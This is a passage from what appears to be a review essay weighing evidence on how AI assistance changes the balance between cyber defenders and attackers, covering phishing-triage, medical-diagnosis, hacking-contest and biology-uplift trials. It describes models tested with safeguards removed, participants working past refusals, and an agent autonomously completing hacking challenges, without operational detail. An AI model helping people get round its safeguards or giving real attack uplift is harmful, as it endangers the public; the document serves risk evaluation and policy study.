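so the model saves time only when C is less than p × T. With a five-minute check and answers that are right 70% of the time, a novice who needs 30 minutes alone would need 14 with the model. An expert who needs eight minutes alone would need 7.4. Both get the same answer, but the expert had less time to save.

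In practice, checking can take longer than this. The reviewers in Tufano's study saved no time even with a complete and correct list, because they still had to confirm each item in the code. Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, took longer with AI tools than without them.

The formula also assumes that people recognise wrong answers, which novices may not. In the reverse-engineering study, three assisted participants reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold, because the model had wrongly suggested one. Each spent at least twice the average time on the function in question. People who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities also tended to understand the program less well, though those who were already struggling may have asked more often.

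### Stronger models may help experts too

One objection is that these results come from weak models. In the example above, if p rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the expert's time falls from 7.4 minutes to 5.4, about a third less than the expert takes working alone. An AI agent that handles a whole investigation rather than a single question should save an expert more time, because T is then about an hour instead of a few minutes.

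Much the same team has since tested this on the same two programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same tool, graded their explanations on the seven facts, and compared the models with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program.

| | Server (out of 7) | File store (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
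| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a model being more than one point behind the best people, rather than just looking for a significant difference. They could rule this out for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on both programs. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file store.

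These agents worked alone, so the study doesn't measure how much they help an expert. Its results do make a gain plausible, because an expert who receives a nearly complete analysis after 11 minutes can spend well over half an hour checking it and still save time. It's unclear how long that check would take on real software, which is often far larger than 450 lines and sometimes deliberately scrambled. No trial published in 2026 appears to have compared experts using models of this strength with experts working without them.

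Evidence from working software projects is mixed. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), an AI system from AISLE found all 12 of the previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in its January 2026 release. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a common tool for transferring data, and the maintainers judged one to be real. Checking five reports to find one real flaw is worthwhile, but rejecting the other four required someone who knows the code well.

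Expertise may also make people better at using AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour hacking contest with an AI assistant. More skilled participants wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results, while many beginners kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. This suggests that AI could widen the gap between strong and weak performers. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the assistant, and only three participants counted as experts, so the results are weak evidence about experienced professionals.

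### What levelling would mean for the balance between the two sides

If AI mainly helps beginners, its effect on security depends on which side has more of them. Suppose most professional defenders are skilled and most would-be attackers are not, with 20 skilled attackers and 1,000 other people who would attack if they knew how. A model that helps only beginners would do nothing for the 20 or for the experts who defend against them. But if it made 2% of the 1,000 competent, the number of capable attackers would double to 40.

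Levelling helps defence most in places that cannot hire experts, such as small hospitals or local councils, where it may determine whether anyone investigates an alert. A security team might have eight experts and four posts that only novices apply for. At the reverse-engineering rates of 0.08 for an expert and 0.04 for an unassisted novice, the four novices do the work of two experts. With a model, their rate rises to 0.07 and they do the work of three and a half experts, so the team's total rises from the equivalent of 10 experts to 11.5, or 15%. A team that had already filled all 12 posts with experts would gain almost nothing.

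Partial understanding is also more useful to a defender than to an attacker. A novice analyst who works out that a suspicious file encrypts data and contacts an outside server has learned enough to raise the alarm, while an attacker who understands half of a program usually cannot break into it. An improvement in average understanding could help defenders while creating few new attackers. However, Tang and colleagues saw some participants with little or no relevant knowledge use the assistant to learn what they needed and solve challenges they could not otherwise have solved. A similar jump in ability would matter for attacks, although contest challenges are simpler than real targets and nobody is defending them.

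The defenders' gain also depends on having experts to catch novices' mistakes. If assisted novices report flaws that don't exist, senior staff lose time checking them, and a team of only novices has nobody who can do so. And if relying on a model keeps beginners from becoming experts, as *Tool and Trainer?* warns, defenders who fill their vacancies with assisted novices today will have fewer people who can check the AI's work in ten years.

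## The case that AI working alone outperforms experts using it

An expert who checks an AI system's work is only useful if they fix more mistakes than they introduce. In several studies the experts did not, and the AI system alone outperformed the experts using it. If that becomes normal, most defender trials measure the wrong thing, because they compare people with and without AI assistance. A tool that raises analysts' scores from 50% to 70% would look like a success even if the tool alone would have scored 80%.

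Few researchers say outright that AI working alone outperforms experts using it, and some whose results support this view warn against acting on it. The best evidence about defenders comes from Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. The control group had no agent, the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts, and the "blind" group got the sorted queue without knowing that AI had sorted it.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain came from

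Each analyst's queue of 25 emails held four malicious emails that the agent had flagged, 19 harmless ones that it had cleared, and two planted errors: a malicious email that it appeared to have cleared and a harmless one that it appeared to have flagged. This gave the agent an apparent precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally. Analysts in the aware group read that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

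Microsoft's product closes any report that the agent judges harmless, so only the emails it labels malicious reach a person. Bono calls this rule "resolve-benign". In the trial, the aware group judged all 25 emails, but Bono calculated afterwards that under this rule they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

Most of the gain comes from removing harmless emails. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an unaided analyst opens eight or nine to reach one. If a perfect agent removes all the harmless ones, every email the analyst opens is malicious. The gain is smaller than eightfold mainly because the aware group spent about 50% longer on each malicious email. It shrinks further when attacks are more common or the agent makes mistakes:

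| Agent's precision and recall | Share of emails that are malicious | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times |

Bono applied the same rule to the blind group and found that the rule accounted for 83% of the 6.5-fold gain. Knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons accounted for the other 17%. Most of the gain therefore reflects automation, since it comes from emails that nobody reads.

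The paper's table of times supports this, although its units look wrong. It gives times per email in seconds, with 2.8 for a malicious email in the aware group, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". The numbers add up if the first two are minutes per email and the last is minutes for the whole queue, since 5 malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50. On that reading, the aware group, who still had to read every email, took about 50 minutes over the 25 emails and the control group about 57, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.47).

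### What the analysts added

Bono does not compare the agent's own score with the team's, but the agent's score is easy to work out. The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so analysts checking its verdicts could only lower its score. They confirmed only 88% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, which gave the assisted team a recall of 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the agent alone. However, the agent's perfect recall is based on just 11 malicious emails, and an agent that catches three quarters of attacks would catch all 11 about 4% of the time.

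A fairer comparison sets the agent's precision and recall both at 0.80, so its F1 is also 0.80. The agent forwards 80% of the attacks to the analysts, who confirm 88% of those, so the team's recall is 0.70. The team's precision rises to 0.88 because the analysts throw out some false alarms. Its F1 is 0.77, a little below the agent's.

The next table applies Bono's rates for each kind of email to 100 reports, 20 of them malicious. The points follow the trial's four-to-one scoring. The results differ slightly from the published averages, which Bono calculated person by person.

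| Who decides | Attacks caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Analyst time | Points (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16 | 4 | none | 140 |
| Analyst checks the flagged emails | 14 | 2 | about 50 min | 134 |
| Analyst checks every email, seeing the verdicts | 16 | 13 | about 200 min | 132 |
| Analyst without the agent | 16 | 29 | about 230 min | 117 |

An analyst who checks the flagged emails removes two false alarms but also dismisses two real attacks. Even before counting the 50 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least as much harm as a missed attack. That might be true where a false alarm locks an executive out of their account, but the trial's scoring treats a missed attack as four times worse. The top three rows are close, and each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so a larger trial could reorder them. It would be much less likely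 to reverse the agent's lead over unaided analysts.

### Over-reliance

The aware group over-relied on the agent, missing 46% of the malicious emails it appeared to have cleared. The control group, who saw no verdict, missed 17% of the same kind (p = 0.001).

The aware group did about as well as the control group on emails the agent wrongly called malicious. They accepted 54% of these planted false alarms, and the control group judged 48% of the same emails malicious. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The data are consistent with that, but both groups were right only about half the time on these emails, and with 56 people in one group and 52 in the other, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

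Some of the over-reliance was sensible, because the analysts knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right and their pay depended partly on speed. Analysts in a busy SOC have the same incentive to skim cleared emails, since rechecking 20 of them will turn up one mistake on average.

Bono uses the result to defend the resolve-benign rule, arguing that people add little by reading emails when they will probably agree with the agent anyway. However, aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and nobody catches any under the rule. In the example of 100 reports, reading the 80 cleared emails finds about two more attacks but adds about 11 false alarms and two and a half hours of work. A bank might accept the extra work, but a small firm with one analyst probably could not.

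The planted errors may not closely resemble real ones, because Bono made them from emails that the agent had judged correctly. Real errors are more likely on odd or ambiguous emails. People may also struggle with those emails, which would make the human check even less useful, or they may recognise something the agent could not.

### What studies in other fields found

The phishing result fits a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread between individual results. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of people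 alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people beat the AI system, the team beat both by 0.46, and where the AI system beat people, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
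| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI system when they shouldn't. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, each improvement in AI moves more tasks from the pattern seen with birds to the one seen with hotel reviews.

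The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose from fixed options, such as "malicious" or "non-malicious". Tasks where people wrote or made something showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI system's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session and never found out when the AI system had been wrong. When participants got explanations without such feedback, teams performed worse than the better of the human or the AI system alone, by 0.31. When participants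 got both, teams outperformed the better of the two by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that offered it may differ in other ways.

Bono does not mention any feedback in the phishing trial, so practice with corrections might have reduced the over-reliance. In real security work, however, an analyst who wrongly clears an email may not find out for months, if ever, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A SOC could give analysts better feedback by slipping known attacks into the queue and telling them the answer straight away.

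### Doctors with and without a model

Medicine has the best-known trial in which an AI system outscored the people using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. All of them could use their normal references, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

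The doctors had access to a tool that was better than they were and gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors wrote poor prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors fell short, so any explanation is still a guess. The "alone" condition also involved a good deal of human work, because the researchers had refined the prompt over several rounds and clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts of each case. Goh and colleagues say that their results do not justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

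Doctors do gain from AI in some settings. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and the gap between AI systems and unaided doctors has widened. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that in experiments, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from a Boston emergency department. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, asking questions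 and ordering tests. On very hard published cases it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

These two studies compare AI systems with doctors who were not using them, so they can't show whether a doctor using MAI-DxO would do better or worse than MAI-DxO alone. The Microsoft comparison did not include specialists, who would normally see the hardest cases. It was also a simulation and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), did not establish what would happen to patients.

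### Hacking competitions

Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour university contest in which people and autonomous agents had access to the same AI models. They ran four agents with three models each on the contest's 17 challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, using about four hours of computing and under $100 in fees. Tang and colleagues think the participants were often the bottleneck because of their vague prompts and missing context. The agents had some advantages, including up to three attempts at each challenge. With the weakest model, the same agent scored only 1,100 points.

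The researchers then asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put them first. In one case the agent had used up its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which it did not have, and a person told it to read the code instead. The developers knew their own tool and which challenges it had failed, so an ordinary user would probably have added less. Even so, a little well-timed guidance helped the agent more than constant chatting with an assistant seems to have helped most participants.

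Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a larger contest held in November 2025, in which 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted 36 challenges over 72 hours. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, from Hack The Box, which ran the event, reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. The contest is sometimes cited as proof that people still win, but people oversaw the AI teams' agents, so it did not test AI working alone.

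That last comparison is weaker than it looks. There were eight times as many human-only teams, so they had many more chances to include an exceptional one, and the models of November 2025 are now a year old. Teams also chose whether to use agents, which may have widened or narrowed the gap. SecurityBrief UK reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only ones, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

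### What people still contribute

People who favor the assisted team argue that average accuracy on typical cases misses the main reasons for keeping people involved. One reason is that attackers adapt. If an attacker finds wording that a widely used agent clears, they can send it to every company that relies on that agent, and under the resolve-benign rule no analyst will see the email. Human analysts make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. The control group's results support this slightly, since people who had not seen the agent's verdict caught 83% of the planted misses.

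A company can get some of this protection by having people read a random sample of cleared emails. If 5% of cleared emails are malicious, as Microsoft's figures imply, a sample of 60 would contain at least one attack about 95% of the time, and reading all 60 would take roughly two hours. Regular samples would show whether the agent was getting worse, though they would probably miss any particular attack.

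People also know things that the AI system does not. An in-house analyst may know that the finance department is expecting an invoice from a new supplier, or that a strange sign-in came from a colleague on holiday. The analysts in the phishing trial were outsiders judging another company's mail, so the trial probably understates what a company's own staff would add, though by an unknown amount. Software can increasingly get some of this knowledge by reading calendars and supplier lists.

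Responsibility is harder to test. When an analyst signs off on a decision, the company has someone who can explain it and answer for it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluate them empirically. Sign-off adds little if the analyst nearly always agrees with the system. The aware group's 46% miss rate suggests that a human check can become a formality within a single session.

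### When a team should beat both its members

A person who reviews an AI system's answers can correct wrong ones and spoil right ones. Let e be the share of the AI system's answers that are wrong, r the share of those errors that the person corrects, and s the share of right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The team is more accurate than AI alone when

e × r > (1 − e) × s.

At 80% precision, 20% of the emails the phishing agent flags are harmless. Analysts corrected 46% of these errors but wrongly dismissed 12% of the real attacks. They fixed errors on 9.2% of flagged emails (0.20 × 0.46) and introduced errors on 9.6% (0.80 × 0.12), so the team is slightly less accurate on these emails than the agent alone.

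The condition gets stricter as AI improves. If only 5% of the flags were wrong and analysts still corrected 46% of those errors, dismissing more than about 2.4% of the real attacks would make the results worse than the AI's alone. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Where a missed attack does more damage than a false alarm, analysts would have to dismiss even fewer real attacks.

A team should therefore outperform both its members when they make different mistakes and a person or rule can identify which of them is right. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either kind alone, because their errors cancelled out. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements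 statistically. But an analyst who has already seen the agent's verdict no longer judges independently.

A SOC could get closer to this by recording an analyst's own verdict before showing the agent's, and investigating only where they disagree. That keeps the analyst's judgment independent but gives up most of the time saved, so it suits a small number of high-stakes alerts. A SOC could also divide the work, giving the analyst and the agent the parts each does better. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected did this by design, and the average result of those three was positive but far from statistically significant.

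### What an AI-alone arm adds to a trial

The AI-alone condition in the diagnosis trial showed that GPT-4 could do the task and that the doctors were not getting the benefit. Without that condition, the trial would have suggested that GPT-4 was no use for diagnosis. The difference matters because a hospital would drop a weak tool but might keep a strong one and change how doctors use it. In the Security Copilot trials, an AI-alone condition would have shown how much of the summary score came from participants pasting in the assistant's text.

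Adding an AI-only arm takes little extra work because it requires no more participants. Goh and colleagues ran their prompt three times on each case and mixed the answers in with the doctors' before grading, so the graders could not favour either. For a fair comparison, researchers should use the same model as the participants, give it the same material, and fix the prompt before seeing any results. Ideally they would test an ordinary prompt as well as an expert's, since results from a prompt that specialists have refined for weeks are a poor guide to what a typical SOC would get.

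An AI-alone score should also be reported with its false alarms. In the table of 100 reported emails, the agent alone caught no more attacks than the unaided analysts and came out ahead because it raised 4 false alarms to their 29. If only 1% of the emails had been malicious, the same agent would still have wrongly flagged about five of every 100, or roughly six for each real attack it caught, and a person could have contributed much more by checking those emails.

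## The case that attackers gain at least as much

An AI system that can explain an unfamiliar program to an analyst can also explain it to an intruder, and one that can troubleshoot an experiment for a vaccine team can do the same for someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Defenders who gain from AI may therefore be no safer if attackers gain as much or more.

In computer security, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit research organisation RAND, come closest to arguing that attackers gain at least as much as defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, they think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can break into many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. In biology, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that language models may be lowering one of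 the main barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise. They want governments and developers either to show that released models don't make dangerous biology easier or to add much stronger safeguards first. Neither group measured the gains of both attackers and defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that AI may also be helping defenders.

The case also rests on differences between attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for attackers, who need only one success, choose the target and the time, and don't need the reliability or bureaucracy that defence requires. An unreliable tool is therefore more useful to them than to defenders. If an intruder has a 2% chance of getting into any one company and makes independent attempts on 50, the chance of getting into at least one is about 64%. If AI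 raises the 2% to 4%, that chance rises to 87%, even though 96% of the attempts still fail, which would be too high a failure rate for a tool used in a SOC.

The same work lists advantages for defenders, who outnumber attackers and can slow them with several layers of protection. Experiments are needed to determine how much AI helps each side.

### The RAND trial of AI-assisted hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-experts attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half had access to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked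 without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, sequences of steps that lead from initial access to a final goal.

AI access mostly had no statistically significant effect on how many people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

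RAND's estimates are not small, but they are uncertain, and a true effect of zero would also fit most of its results. On the easiest chain, the estimates are about the same size as the accuracy gains of novices and professionals in the Security Copilot trials. That similarity is partly coincidence, because Microsoft measured points on a test and RAND measured whether people completed the whole chain.

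Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI (about 55% less time), and technical participants 1.4 times faster (about 29% less). Both savings are larger than Microsoft's estimates for defenders, but RAND's differences were again not significant, and they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, those people were probably slow, so the figures would understate the time AI saved everyone else.

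Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar pattern. One of the two researchers, an undergraduate with no hacking experience, worked through contest challenges with an AI agent and found it most useful at the start, for overview, structure and guidance. The study had one participant and no control group, so it is only an illustration.

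If AI helps attackers mainly by getting people started, a trial like RAND's will miss much of the effect, because everyone in it had already agreed to attempt the attacks. Outside a trial, AI could increase the number of attackers by helping people who would otherwise give up at the first obstacle, even if it barely changed the success rate of those who would have tried anyway.

The models' safeguards hindered participants to some extent. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made people less efficient.

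### The same challenges a few months later

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs by itself, using Claude models from early 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and almost none completed the harder challenges.

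This retest was not a trial, because the researchers did not assign novices to use the agent and already knew the challenges. But they contributed so little that a novice who could install the software would probably have done nearly as well. An agent carries out the steps itself, while a chatbot only gives advice, which the novices in the trial often couldn't carry out.

Other measurements suggest that results from 2025 go out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. If that pace has held, the length has grown about tenfold since August 2025. Epoch AI's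 *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. However, Anthropic released that model only to selected organisations, so ordinary attackers could not use it.

There is less evidence about skilled attackers. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the NeuroGrid contest, AI-assisted teams overall completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams in the same time, but among elite teams the ratio was up to 4.1. Unless that gap only reflects which teams chose to use AI, it suggests AI helps skilled attackers as well as beginners.

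### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest laboratory trial suggests that AI helps novices much less with physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder.

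Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They attempted five tasks that together served as a safe stand-in for the skills needed to produce a virus. Both the AI group and the control group could use the internet. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the researchers blocked AI tools and messaging for the control group. The researchers graded the samples without knowing who had produced them.

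In the trial's main outcome, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected 40% with AI and 19% without it. Experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had predicted 27% and 12%. Nine successes in total are too few to rule out either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

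The AI group did slightly better on smaller measures. On the task with the clearest difference, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this estimate only after seeing that few people had finished.

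Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a hand movement looks like.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an OpenAI model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices can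 do alone.

### Biology problems on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models.

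Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so they were right about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices with AI outperformed those without it on seven of the eight question sets. They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

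Only ten of the 57 participants answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule rather than at random. The other 47 worked on the two longer sets, usually on one task each. On one of those sets, people with AI did no better, possibly because everyone had already received the most useful published paper.

AI alone often outperformed the novices using it, the same pattern as in the trial of GPT-4 with doctors, so a person who learned to rely on the models more might do better than these participants did. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure comes largely from participants' written comments, so it may miss refusals they didn't mention. It still contrasts with the RAND trial, where half of the AI users met refusals.

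### Written attack plans

AI developers mostly test whether a model helps people write an attack plan, because nobody can let participants carry one out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, in which Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model and others had an ordinary search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

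The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures and equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one they had written without AI. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a retest no longer found a material improvement.

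The standard is strict, so "no material uplift" in biology does not rule out some uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases, but the biology plans were not materially better than plans people wrote with a search engine. As in the laboratory trial, good advice did not reliably lead to good results.

Anthropic runs smaller trials and reports them in its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run a trial of this kind. It presumably leaves out older models, since OpenAI had published a trial in 2024. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, with or without a Claude model whose safeguards the company had removed. Anthropic compared the model with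 the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an attacker to use. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the work. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, and those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The older model's better result shows how much results vary with groups of about ten, although the Opus 4.5 group could also spread its hours over an extra day.

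*Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's newer trials mainly test whether a model can replace top experts in designing new weapons. The review agrees that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, probably can't, but objects that this judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts.

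### Why the trials may understate what attackers gain

The models' age is the biggest reason in computer security, where the retest overturned the main result within months. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work even with a stronger model, so the laboratory results have probably become outdated more slowly. But the Active Site researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later tools make fewer errors in planning experiments.

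Participants were also inexperienced with AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, which the models could have examined. Heavier users did no better on the task the researchers checked, so more use without better technique may not help.

Real attackers also have more time and freedom than study participants. RAND allowed eight hours. Active Site blocked email and messaging and asked people not to study outside the sessions. A determined attacker can work for months, ask other people for help and switch to another model after a refusal.

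### Why the trials may overstate the harm

RAND's challenges used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. Participants didn't have to avoid detection, and no SOC could cut off their access. They also knew there was a weakness to find, while a real intruder may spend days on a system that has none. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges are becoming too easy to be useful and call for tests with active defenders. Those tests are costly, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

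Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, and it simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention. The written plans have a different weakness, because experts could only estimate whether they would work.

Developers also often test models without safeguards, which aren't available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, the generally available version, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and security tasks. How well such safeguards protect against misuse depends on how easily people can get around them, and Zhang's participants seem to have had little trouble getting around those of 2025.

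### Attacker and defender trials compared

The table lists the attacker trials beside the main defender trials. "Points" are percentage points, and "n.s." means not significant. The comparison groups also differ in whether they could use the open internet.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect of AI access | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Attack: three hacking chains | No AI | Chain completed | Easiest chain: novices +18 points, technical people +5 (mostly n.s.) | UK AISI |
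| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Attack: laboratory work | Internet, no AI | Core tasks completed | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (n.s.) | Funders include Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Attack: laboratory work | Internet, no AI | Success at first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without (n.s.) | Los Alamos |
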